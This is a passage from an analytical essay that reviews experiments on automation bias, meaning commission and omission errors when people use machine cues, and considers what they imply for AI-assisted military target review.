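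- One had opened the readings, remembered them correctly, and followed the aid anyway.

Eleven people are too few for reliable proportions, but the results suggest that knowingly overriding good evidence is the least common way to make a commission error. They also suggest that, in the invented case of the farm truck, the officer could play the earlier footage and not take it in. A record that an officer opened a file would then be weak evidence that the officer had considered its contents.

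### A preference for doing something

Another possible explanation is that some students preferred acting to waiting, a preference that has little to do with computers. In the flight simulator, the aid usually recommended pressing a button when the gauges implied doing nothing or pressing a different one.

The car and reactor scenarios tested this. For half the students, the computer warned of overheating while the gauges looked normal, and for the other half it was the reverse. In the reactor scenario, students leaned towards the computer when it called for a shutdown (an average of 0.36) and about equally towards the gauges when the gauges did (−0.38). Students in the car scenario showed the same preference for stopping, but only in a safe neighbourhood.

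The students may have chosen to act because acting was the way to avoid the worst outcome. Stopping a car and shutting down a reactor are both cautious things to do. The scenarios therefore don't quite support the idea that reviewers will lean towards approving a nomination in a targeting system because it also proposes an action. Which option looks cautious to a military crew depends on the situation. A Patriot crew that fears an incoming missile may think it safer to fire, while an analyst with a day to study a building may think it safer to wait.

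### Pilots and radiologists

Professionals made the same errors. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew a simulated route from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that the cockpit had five indicators of an engine fire besides the computer's warning message. When a false fire message appeared, almost all of them shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running. In a study by other researchers, 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots using paper checklists.

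Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who reported feeling accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but that may be because conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check things. If so, telling target reviewers that they will have to answer for mistakes may change little.

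The pilots also tended to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had not been there, much like the students who recalled a normal nitrogen flow. This is a problem for anyone who investigates a strike by interviewing the people involved, because a reviewer could honestly report seeing a launcher tube that was never in the image. The system's logs would help by showing what was on the screen, but they don't record what the reviewer noticed.

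Experience seems to reduce commission errors without eliminating them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82% correctly when it was right and 46% when it was wrong. Part of each drop comes from losing the help of a correct suggestion, since the comparison is with correct suggestions rather than unaided reading.

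### What later reviews found

By 2012, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt had reviewed 74 papers. They called automation bias "a fairly robust and generic effect across research fields", according to *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. Lyell and Coiera (2017) were more cautious in *Automation bias and verification complexity*. They found that researchers reported the bias in very different ways and that few reported whether it was statistically significant relative to a control condition. Much of the literature therefore lacks the comparison that makes Skitka's omission result persuasive.

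Lyell and Coiera also found the bias in people who had only one task, usually a diagnosis that was hard to verify. Deciding whether a blurred shape is a launcher is closer to diagnosis than to watching a gauge, so the finding suggests that relieving analysts of other work would not be enough to prevent the bias in targeting.

The reviews are mostly pessimistic about remedies. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias in individuals or teams, though Skitka's lesson did reduce commission errors. Seeing the aid fail also reduced them in Manzey and colleagues' second experiment. Two of the 44 students who had seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session followed a wrong one at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had not. That experiment did not test omission errors.

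Asking people to verify has worked less well. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports little success in getting clinicians to check their software's advice. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 newer studies and found that explanations of AI output often fail to make decisions more accurate and can strengthen misplaced trust. More effort spent on verification did help. Because they searched for studies of over-reliance, their review cannot show how common the bias is. They also treat automation bias and complacency as interchangeable, so their conclusions do not separate the two errors.

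### How close are these tasks to targeting?

Like people at a targeting desk, the students in the simulator divided their attention between a machine's cues and other evidence, had limited time, and used a machine that was usually right. But the other evidence in the simulator was perfect and on the same screen. A target reviewer may have to find such evidence in another database, as with the analyst's notes on the Minab school, and it may be ambiguous. Reviewers may therefore accept a larger share of false cues than the students did, though fewer of those acceptances would count as commission errors, because reviewers would have less evidence to check the cues against.

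The omission figures are even harder to transfer to targeting. Unaided students missed only 3% of the events because a gauge in a red zone is easy to see and they knew exactly what to look for. People in drone video can be hard to see, and analysts in Iraq and Syria overlooked many of them for reasons unrelated to software. Experiments in which soldiers and officers make targeting decisions are a better guide to the rates, but the laboratory work is strong evidence that an aid can cause people to miss things they would otherwise have noticed.

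The two settings also differ in feedback, which probably makes the laboratory results too optimistic. The students saw the aid fail about a dozen times in little more than an hour, and reliable gauges let them detect each failure. A reviewer who approves a strike on a false label may not learn of the mistake for months, if ever, and so may never have the experience that made Manzey's students more careful.

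## Do soldiers and officers act on wrong target cues?

Several research groups have tested this by giving cadets, soldiers or civilians simulated targets along with advice that was sometimes wrong. Their findings range from strong deference to outright distrust. Some of the disagreement is real, but some of it arises because researchers counted different things as following or rejecting a cue.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

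*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail as clues.

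After five practice rounds with feedback, each person classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some of the features partly or fully hidden. In about eight in nine rounds, a "team member" then offered an identification, and participants could keep their first answer or change it. In the other rounds, they got no advice and their first answer stood. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested. The experimenters randomized whether the advice was right.

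People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With only two possible answers, random advice disagrees with a person about half the time, so people apparently followed the advice in nearly half of the disagreements. That is a lot of deference, but it is not a rate of commission errors, because it includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one.

Most participants were also bad at the task. In the practice rounds, with no time limit and nothing hidden, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five aircraft, while guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following the advice of a well-tested algorithm, so it would be harsh to call that bias.

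Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted chance of changing an answer was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% for people in the middle and 16% for people at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. However, these figures don't show who is more likely to take bad advice.

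People deferred most often to a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was not well tested, they deferred more often to the algorithm than to the analyst.

### The same task at West Point

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. To measure automation bias, they used only rounds in which the adviser was an algorithm and enough of the aircraft was visible to check the advice. They counted a person as biased in a round if he or she switched from the right answer to the algorithm's wrong one.

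The cadets did this in 20 of 516 rounds (3.9%) and the civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). These percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the totals include rounds in which the advice was right. A second analysis covered only the 870 rounds with wrong advice and complete data, and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes toward it. The rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, about double the earlier rates, as expected if half the advice was wrong.

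The adjusted rates still seem to include rounds in which a person's first answer was wrong and the algorithm gave the same wrong answer. The algorithm could not have misled anyone in those rounds, because the person had no different answer to switch to. Excluding them raises the rates again.

| Rounds counted | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with advice from an algorithm | 3.9% | 9.0% |
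| Only rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Only rounds with wrong advice after a right first answer (rough estimate) | 11% | 35% |

The last row divides the adjusted rates by each group's accuracy during practice, which was 77% for the cadets and 52% for the civilians. These figures are rough because the real rounds were harder than the practice. If the cadets' accuracy fell to 65% in the real rounds, for example, their figure would be about 13%.

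The gap between the groups may therefore be wider than the published gap. But the civilians were close to guessing which aircraft they saw, so they had little reason to stick to their first answers. Adjusting for practice scores should in principle account for this, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more discerning, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were less inclined to think it more accurate than people. But neither background in AI nor attitudes to it predicted who followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The civilians came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

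The cadets changed their answers about as often for an algorithm (6.5% of rounds) as for a human analyst (6.1%). Testing made a larger difference. They changed 8.5% of their answers for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still being tested. Some of what the study calls automation bias may therefore be a willingness to take advice from anyone who seems qualified. The paper's summary table gives a higher overall rate of changed answers, 14% instead of about 6.5%, and does not explain the difference.

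### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the civilians in 45.1%. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. This conclusion looks wrong because of how they appear to have counted rejections.

The study reports selecting rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the person's first answer, but its totals are too large for that. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, or 1,180 in all, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an algorithm. That gives about 524 rounds with an algorithm's advice, and the study counts 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, and the study counts 1,592. Totals covering only contradictions would be about half as large.

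The totals therefore seem to include rounds in which the algorithm's advice matched the cadet's first answer. Since the study defines following advice as switching to it, a cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, received matching advice, and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

The size of the result supports this reading. If about half of the cadets' 516 rounds had correct advice, their 229 "rejections" would make up nearly 90% of those rounds. Cadets who got 77% of the practice aircraft right are unlikely to have turned down good advice that often, so most of them probably had the right answer already.

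Measuring aversion would require counting only the rounds in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in a first answer, but a more serious problem is that it includes people who agreed with the algorithm. That problem does not affect the counts of people misled by wrong advice, since those people must have switched answers.

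### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Better evidence of aversion comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a decision support system that a military uses for targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

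Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. The difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky (2026), summarizing the work in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

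These participants and their task were closer to real targeting than those at West Point, and the sample was much larger. The result is good evidence against the idea that military personnel will approve anything simply because a machine proposed it.

The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* compares AI tools with "traditional intelligence-based targeting", so its main result concerns which source people prefer and provides less evidence about commission errors. An officer could approve fewer nominations from the software than from an analyst and still approve most of the software's false ones. To measure the rate of commission errors, researchers would need to include false nominations, give participants evidence against them, and count the approvals.

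Preferring human sources is not necessarily a mistake, because a participant was wrong to hold back only if the strike was justified. An officer who wants stronger grounds before approving a strike that would kill many civilians may be acting as the law requires. But if the officer would accept the same evidence from a human analyst without question, the source is influencing a decision that should rest on the evidence.

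According to the abstract, explanatory features led to more thoughtful evaluations and less aversion, which is encouraging if the added detail is accurate. But detail can also make a false cue more convincing. At Minab, a fuller display of the database record would have given planners more reasons to believe that the school was a military site. Romeo and Conti's review also found this effect, and the Israeli result does not rule it out.

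*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of moral advice in military decisions, also found distrust. Participants advised by a robot often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none described following its advice blindly. These accounts are weak evidence of how people behave, since few would admit to doing so. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a false fire warning also said afterwards that the warning alone was not enough. The distrust may also not extend to target cues, because a soldier who doubts a machine's moral judgment may still trust it to recognise a truck.

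### Trainee gunners in Australia

In the Australian Army's simulation, the cue was on the screen while people were deciding. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 81 trainee officers to play a gunner protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds, in which a stranger approached with a rifle, another gun, a camera or a phone. Trainees could click a mouse to shoot, but were supposed to do so only if they saw hostile intent.

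Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those from a computer-vision system, and others had no labels. The incorrect labels appeared with both armed and harmless people, so following one could mean shooting a harmless person or failing to shoot an armed one.

The labels had no statistically significant effect. In the first round, with clear footage, 54 trainees decided correctly 78.6% of the time with correct labels, 78.2% with no labels and 75.9% with incorrect labels. In the second round, with blurred footage and 27 trainees, the figures were 69.4%, 66.7% and 72.2% respectively. The paper assigns these percentages to one of its two sets of clips, but they average to the overall rate for both. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues argue that optimists and pessimists about military AI both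 assume too readily that people will pay attention to it.

The experiment was too small to show that the labels had no effect. With clear footage, there were about 216 decisions for each kind of label, so the margin of error on a difference between two kinds is roughly 8 percentage points, and with blurred footage it is about 12. Incorrect labels could have misled these trainees as often as wrong advice misled the West Point cadets, and the experiment might well not have detected the effect.

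In one set of clips, many trainees mistook an unusually shaped camera for a weapon. The statistical model estimates that, when the footage was clear, the labels were incorrect and the stranger wore military clothing, trainees decided correctly 94% of the time if the stranger carried a rifle but only 32% if the stranger carried the camera.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless say that the trainees hesitated to shoot. By their reading, decisions in the clear footage were correct 96.1% of the time when the trainees should have held fire, but only 68.9% when they should have shot. However, those percentages fit the rest of the results only if they describe what the trainees chose to do, which is how the figure's caption describes them. In that case, nearly a third of the shots were at people holding a camera or phone, so the trainees shot too readily.

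Correct labels should have helped with the camera, but they made no measurable difference in those clips. This may be a better example of people disregarding correct machine advice than the 45% from West Point. But the trainees had good reason to disregard the labels. The researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong, half of the labelled clips had incorrect labels, and many trainees said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing one mistake.

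### Why the results disagree

Two experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference in simulated decisions to kill. Participants tried to tell enemy combatants from civilians in ambiguous images, and a robot then agreed or disagreed with them. Its disagreements were random, but participants reversed their identifications to match. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen, and making it more humanlike increased trust only modestly.

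The rates at West Point may have been lower because the cadets answered before they received advice. Anyone who answers first has at least looked at the evidence, which many of the students who made commission errors in the life-support simulator had not done. On a targeting screen, the box and its label usually appear before the analyst has formed an opinion, so analysts may accept wrong cues more often than the cadets did.

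Answering first is not enough protection, because Holbrook and colleagues' participants also made a judgment before the robot gave a different answer, and they still deferred to it. The Australian trainees saw the labels while deciding and mostly ignored them. How clearly people could see the target may explain more of the difference. The trainees said the labels affected them more in the blurred footage, although their decisions do not show this.

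The machine's reliability probably matters too. The advice in the aircraft experiments was right only half the time, and the labels in the Australian clips were no more accurate. Useful targeting software has to be right far more often than that. Lyell and Coiera's review, which Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite, found that people make more errors with an aid that is consistently accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has confirmed 500 correct labels in a row has good reason to trust the next one, and may not look closely at it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to create that kind of trust, since even the cadets took a median of only 12 minutes.

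Time pressure was also unlike that of real operations. The aircraft task gave people only a few seconds, but they had to answer a simple question about three visible features. The Australian trainees had about 20 seconds to watch one person, and some complained that the clips felt too long. That is plenty of time to see whether someone is raising a rifle, but very little to decide whether a named man belongs to an armed group.

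High stakes could make people either more or less willing to rely on a machine. In the Israeli experiments, participants were more reluctant to rely on the software when the expected harm to civilians was greater, but refusing a strike had no downside for them. For a Patriot crew, holding fire can also lead to deaths, so the Israeli result does not show that people distrust machines whenever lives are at stake.

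A survey also leaves out the organisation that people work for. The Israeli finding of aversion seems hard to reconcile with the account of an intelligence officer who told Yuval Abraham that he spent 20 seconds on each name from Lavender. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think that early reports of operators having only seconds were probably wrong, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the officers' personal trust in the software may have mattered little. People who would be sceptical in a survey can still approve target after target at work because their orders allow it or they have a quota to meet.

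Wrongful approvals also increase with the number of nominations. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 in a day. If one nomination in ten is false in both cases and reviewers approve 8.3% of the false ones, the adjusted rate for the cadets, the first process would lead to about one wrongful approval a year and the second to about 150, even with the same care taken over each target.

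These experiments give good reason to doubt that trained people will follow whatever cue they are shown, at least when they can see the evidence and have been told that the machine makes mistakes. They give much less reason to expect the same restraint from a tired analyst whose software is nearly always right. The 8.3% is best read as a figure for favourable conditions, not an estimate for a working targeting cell.

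### The missing half of the question

All these results concern what people do when they receive a cue. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin state that their design measures only errors of commission. When the cadets received no advice, they could not revise their first answer, so the study could not show whether the lack of advice had affected them. The cadets also knew in each round which aircraft they had to judge, and never had to find one that the machine had missed.

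The same holds for Horowitz and Kahn's 9,000 participants, who did the identical task. In Holbrook and colleagues' experiments, the robot influenced people by disagreeing with them, and disagreement is also a cue. The Israeli experiments compared responses to recommended strikes, and neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions testing whether participants noticed something the system had failed to report.

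The Australian clips without labels come closest to testing for omission errors, but they show how trainees perform without software, not how they perform when software misses something. A trainee who sees no labels anywhere has no reason to infer from a missing label that the stranger is unarmed. The researchers could have tested for omission errors by labelling the tank, the cabin and the friendly soldiers but not the stranger's rifle, then comparing how often trainees noticed the rifle in that clip and in the same clip with no labels.

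## Why do people overlook what the machine has not marked?

Visual search experiments can test for omission errors directly. Researchers put something important in plain view, leave it unmarked, and count how many people find it. The results suggest two ways the officer in the launcher case could have overlooked the four people by the wall.

The officer may have stopped searching too soon. The software usually marks people, and it had marked a launcher but nobody near it, so the officer concluded that nobody was there and saw no reason to check the rest of the picture. That inference is reasonable if the software rarely misses anyone.

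Or the officer may never have reached any conclusion about people, because of attentional narrowing. In that case, the box caught the officer's eye, and comparing the launcher with older images took up all of his or her attention until approval. This could happen even with software that detects only vehicles, where the absence of marks on people gives no information about whether any are present.

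The people go unseen in both cases, so counting misses does not show which one occurred. Eye tracking can help. *Errors in visual search*, an eye-tracking study of cues, separates misses in which observers never look near the target from misses in which they look at it without recognising it. If the officer stopped early, an eye tracker would probably show no glances at the wall. If the launcher was absorbing the officer's attention, the officer might have looked at the people without noticing them.

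When the students in the NASA-funded flight simulator missed events that the aid had not announced, they probably took the aid's silence to mean that nothing was there. The failure gave them no cue to look elsewhere.

### How a cue shortens a search

A cue can lead to misses even if the person using it is perfectly attentive. Warden (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Search Performance*, describes a standard model in which a person checks objects one at a time and stops on finding the target. If there are N objects and each takes t seconds to check, the average search time is

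a + tN/2

where a is the time needed to respond. The N is halved because the person gets through about half of the objects before reaching the target. With a cue that is always right, the person checks only one object, and the time falls to a + t.

A cue shortens the search, and the person would have spent the saved time looking at other things. Suppose an officer is searching 20 patches of ground, one of which contains a launcher and another a family, and each patch takes half a second to check. Without a cue, finding the launcher takes about five seconds on average, and there is an even chance that the officer comes across the family first. With a cue, it takes half a second, and the officer never sees the family unless he or she keeps looking afterward.

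The model is too simple, since people take in more than one thing at a glance. But it explains why a faster search can be less safe. The officer used to have to look around, which helped protect the family.

### The nuclear device beside the tank

The classic experiment on this question comes from research for the US Army on helmet displays. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested eight civilians from the University of Illinois and eight Army personnel from the officer training corps and the National Guard.

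Each participant sat in a room about three metres across, with pictures of hilly terrain on three of its walls, and wore glasses that simulated a helmet display. Participants had to find a tank, a soldier or a land mine in each scene while watching a bar on the display and pressing a button when it passed a marker. The display always cued tanks but never soldiers. An arrow pointed towards the tank and turned into a lock-on symbol when the tank came into view.

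One scene in ten also contained a nuclear device, within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The researchers had told participants that finding it took priority over everything else, and they made it stand out from the background more than the other targets, but the display never cued it.

Participants found 98% of the tanks and soldiers. They found the device in 72% of the scenes where it was near an uncued soldier, but in only 53% of those where it was near a cued tank. This gap of 19 percentage points would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.002), although with so few participants the true gap could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 points. The pattern was the same whether the participants were soldiers or civilians.

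The gap is hard to interpret because a tank does not look like a soldier and the device never appeared beside an uncued tank, so some of the difference could come from the tank itself. The researchers made a fair comparison with mines, half of which had cues. People found the cued mines much faster, but the device never appeared beside a mine.

The other problem is that each scene ended as soon as the participant reported something, so a "miss" means that the participant reported the tank or soldier first. Since the arrow led participants quickly to the tank, they had less time to come across the device, just as in the model above. Some might have seen it if the scene had stayed up for another ten seconds. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish narrowed attention from a shortened search. This matters less if real reviewers also move on to the next nomination once they have confirmed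 the current one.

Participants missed the device 47 times in 100 beside a cued tank and 28 times in 100 beside an uncued soldier. Even if the two situations are otherwise comparable, the cue accounts for only 19 of the 47 misses, or about 40%. An investigator looking at one such miss could not assume that the person would have found the device without the cue.

The style of display may also have mattered. Half the participants saw the lock-on symbol over the tank itself, much as Maven draws a box around an object, and a compass scale along the real horizon. The other half saw both in fixed places on the display, and they found the device less often. The difference was borderline significant when the device was beside an uncued soldier (p = 0.05). It was not significant beside a cued tank, though the trend was the same. Soldiers never had a lock-on symbol, so its position cannot explain the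 advantage in those scenes. Yeh and colleagues suggest that tying the display to the terrain drew people's attention outwards.

### How like a civilian was the device?

Like the people by the wall, the device was in view but unmarked, close to a marked object, and more important than that object.

In other respects the participants had an easier job than a target reviewer. The device was conspicuous, while people in drone video may appear as a few grey pixels. Participants also knew exactly what the device looked like and had been told to prioritize it. A reviewer whose main task is to confirm launchers may not have been told to prioritize civilians, and may not know whether to look for a child in a doorway or washing on a line.

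However, the device was in only a tenth of the scenes, and participants were much better at finding things they expected to see. In a town, a reviewer should expect people near most targets and may look for them routinely, and so may miss them less often than participants missed the device. In open desert, civilians might be as rare as the device.

The device was also a target, so reporting it counted as a success, just like reporting a tank. A reviewer who notices a family has instead found a reason to delay or cancel a strike. That could lead a conscientious reviewer to look harder, or one with a quota to meet to look less carefully. An experiment about finding weapons cannot show which is more likely. The 19-point difference is therefore evidence that a cue can make people miss something important nearby, but it should not be used to estimate how often this happens with drone video.

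### Cues that are sometimes wrong

The cues in the 1998 study were never wrong, and Yeh and colleagues suggested testing whether people would look around more if the cues were sometimes wrong. In *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), Yeh and Wickens ran this test with 16 military personnel, who flew a simulated drone and searched for camouflaged targets. The cues were either 100% or 75% reliable.

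Cues narrowed attention less when they were less reliable. *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays* (Yeh, 2000) reports that people detected unexpected targets beside a cued object more often when the cueing was "only partially reliable". This makes sense, because someone who has followed an arrow to an empty hillside has to look around for the real target and may find other things while searching.

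If the finding holds for targeting software, people will be more likely to overlook an unmarked family as the software gets better at finding launchers. Less accurate software would not necessarily save lives, because it would also send people to the wrong place more often.

A larger and more recent test found much weaker narrowing of attention. Warden ran three experiments, using a desktop screen, an augmented-reality headset and a virtual-reality scene that people moved through. Participants looked for a routine target, which sometimes had a cue, and for a rarer but more important target, which never did. In a pooled analysis of about 120 people, participants missed the important target four or five percentage points more often when the routine target had a cue (95% confidence interval −1 to 10). The effect was only 0.12 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

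Warden rightly points out that errors rose in all three experiments, and that there were too few trials with the important target to detect a small effect. But the interval is narrow enough to rule out a 19-point effect in these tasks, and it barely overlaps the 1998 range of 9 to 30 points. Small experiments that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect they find, and the 1998 experiment had only 16 participants. The true effect is probably smaller than the 1998 headline figures, although the tasks also differed.

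Wrong cues had a much larger effect in Warden's experiments. People made more errors when the cue marked the wrong object than when it marked the right one, by 1.1 to 1.6 standard deviations. Part of the difference comes from losing the help of a correct cue. Even so, the evidence that people follow a wrong cue is much stronger than the evidence that a correct cue stops them from noticing something beside it.

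### Giving up the search

In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) tested more directly whether cues make people stop searching early. Their 163 participants, most of whom took part online, looked for a letter T among Ls on a background made to look like breast tissue in a mammogram. A third of the 300 screens contained a T.

One group saw no cues. The others sometimes saw a red circle around one of the letters. For the "reliable" group, the circle was on the T in 75% of the screens that had one, compared with only 25% for the "unreliable" group.

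When the circle was on the wrong letter, the reliable group found the T only 42% of the time, compared with 63% for people who saw no circles. The unreliable group found it 62% of the time, so a wrong circle did them no measurable harm. The reliable group seems to have missed more Ts because they stopped searching sooner. On screens with a circle but no T, they gave up after an average of 3.3 seconds, while the other two groups searched for about 4.5 seconds.

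The reliable group also stopped searching sooner when there was no circle, after 3.5 seconds compared with 4.4 for people without cues, as they would if they took the lack of a circle to mean that there was nothing to find. Stopping sooner did no harm here, because screens without a circle never contained a T for this group. But the participants had not worked that out, and on average they guessed that 18% of such screens had one.

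Some of the haste was sensible. In the reliable group, 125 screens had a circle on the wrong letter, and 25 of these had a T somewhere else. So someone who checked the circle and saw an L had a one-in-five chance of finding a T by searching on, compared with one in three for a person who saw no circles. Participants put the chance at 23%, which is about right. (Moher and colleagues give the correct answer as 12.5%, but that figure divides by all the screens with a circle, including those where the circle was on the T.)

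Good judgment is only part of the explanation. In the unreliable group, when a circle was wrong, there was a 43% chance of a T elsewhere, so a sensible searcher would have kept looking for longer than usual. But these participants searched no longer than people without circles. People seem to relax when a cue is good without searching longer to compensate when it is bad.

Part of the effect may be automatic. Moher found in an earlier experiment that a conspicuous object made people stop searching sooner, even though it was never the target. In an experiment by Drew and colleagues, people looked at less of the display when it had marks on it. This suggests that the two explanations for the launcher officer's mistake partly overlap, because a box that draws the eye can also help end the search.

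The circles still helped overall. The reliable group found 78% of all Ts, compared with 63% for people without cues. The Ts that the circle missed were a quarter of the total but nearly two thirds of those the group failed to find.

It made no difference which Ts went unmarked in that experiment, but in targeting it matters a great deal what the software leaves unmarked. If it marks only vehicles, it helps reviewers find more launchers but may make them more likely to miss the people nearby, whom it never marks. Average detection across everything in the scene could improve greatly while reviewers got worse at noticing civilians.

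It is uncertain how far these results apply to targeting. The participants were looking for letters, nothing was at stake, and they got no feedback after the practice round. Military reviewers may be more thorough when lives depend on it. But they may also have hundreds of nominations to get through, which would give them a stronger reason to stop early than the participants had.

### When every box is wrong

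A circle on the wrong letter can lead to a false answer, and it leaves the real target unmarked. The US Air Force studied this problem in a military setting, with real radar images and a real detection algorithm. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (1997), See, Davis and Kuperman asked 12 volunteers at an Air Force base to find a Scud missile launcher in 180 images taken from an aircraft. None of the volunteers had used radar in operations. Each image also contained a truck that looked like the launcher and a communications van.

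The volunteers saw every image twice, once without help and once with four boxes where the algorithm had found likely objects. They could click anywhere, even outside the boxes, and could switch the boxes off. They clicked on the launcher 79% of the time both with and without the boxes, but the boxes raised their average confidence rating from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale.

The equal averages concealed large differences, which depended on what the boxes marked.

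| Correct clicks on the launcher | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boxes | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| Four boxes, none on a vehicle | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Boxes on the launcher and the similar truck | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| Boxes on all three vehicles | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

Where there were trees and the volunteers needed help the most, they did worse when all four boxes were false alarms than when they had no help. On open ground, where the launcher was easy to see, they ignored the false boxes and found it every time.

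A single failure by the algorithm could therefore lead a volunteer to make both errors with one click. A volunteer who clicked on a boxed patch of trees followed a false cue and also overlooked a launcher that had no box. The equivalent in a real strike would be attacking the farm truck while an unmarked launcher stood across the road. However, See and colleagues did not report where the wrong clicks fell, so it is unclear how many were of this kind. Some may have landed on the similar truck, which also had no box.

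There is also reason to doubt the size of the drop. See and colleagues had not planned this analysis, and the figures for "no boxes" cover all 180 images, while each of the other rows covers only 60. The images the algorithm got wrong may have been harder for people too. In the third row of the table, volunteers found the launcher among scattered trees only 53% of the time even when it had a box, which suggests that some images were harder than others. Everyone also saw the same images without boxes, so the researchers could have compared performance on the same images with and without them, but they did not report doing so.

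Research on mammograms supports the idea that one failure can cause both errors. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that people searching for cancers missed more cancers and raised more false alarms when the software put its prompt in the wrong place.

The radar volunteers kept searching when the boxes were wrong. Among scattered trees, they took an average of 14.5 seconds to find the launcher when all the boxes were false, compared with 8.6 seconds when there were no boxes, and their confidence fell. They seem to have realised the boxes were no help. But their task was to say where the launcher was, so they knew there was one to find. A reviewer checking a courtyard for civilians does not know whether any are there, and may stop searching because the screen looks empty.

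## Does reducing one error increase the other?

If people stop searching because the screen looks empty, an obvious remedy is to have the software mark more possible targets. Designers can often do this by lowering the detection threshold, without building a better detector. However, this also produces more false alarms, and each one gives the reviewer another chance to make a commission error. If there are enough false alarms, people may also start to ignore the marks altogether.

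### How a threshold works

A detector typically scores each patch of an image by how closely the patch resembles what the detector was built to find. The designer picks a threshold, and the software flags every patch that scores above it.

Suppose a civilian detector gives a score of 0.95 to a woman standing in a road, 0.5 to a bush about the size of a person, and 0.4 to a man half hidden in shade. With a threshold of 0.6, the software flags the woman and misses the man. To catch the man, the designer has to set the threshold below 0.4, but then the software also flags the bush.

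Lowering the threshold never removes a flag, so misses can only fall or stay the same, while false alarms can only rise or stay the same. A better detector avoids this trade-off by giving the man a higher score than the bush. A sharper camera or more training footage might achieve that, but changing the threshold cannot.

A lower threshold also cannot reduce omissions of objects the detector was not designed to detect. A vehicle detector, for example, will not mark people at any threshold.

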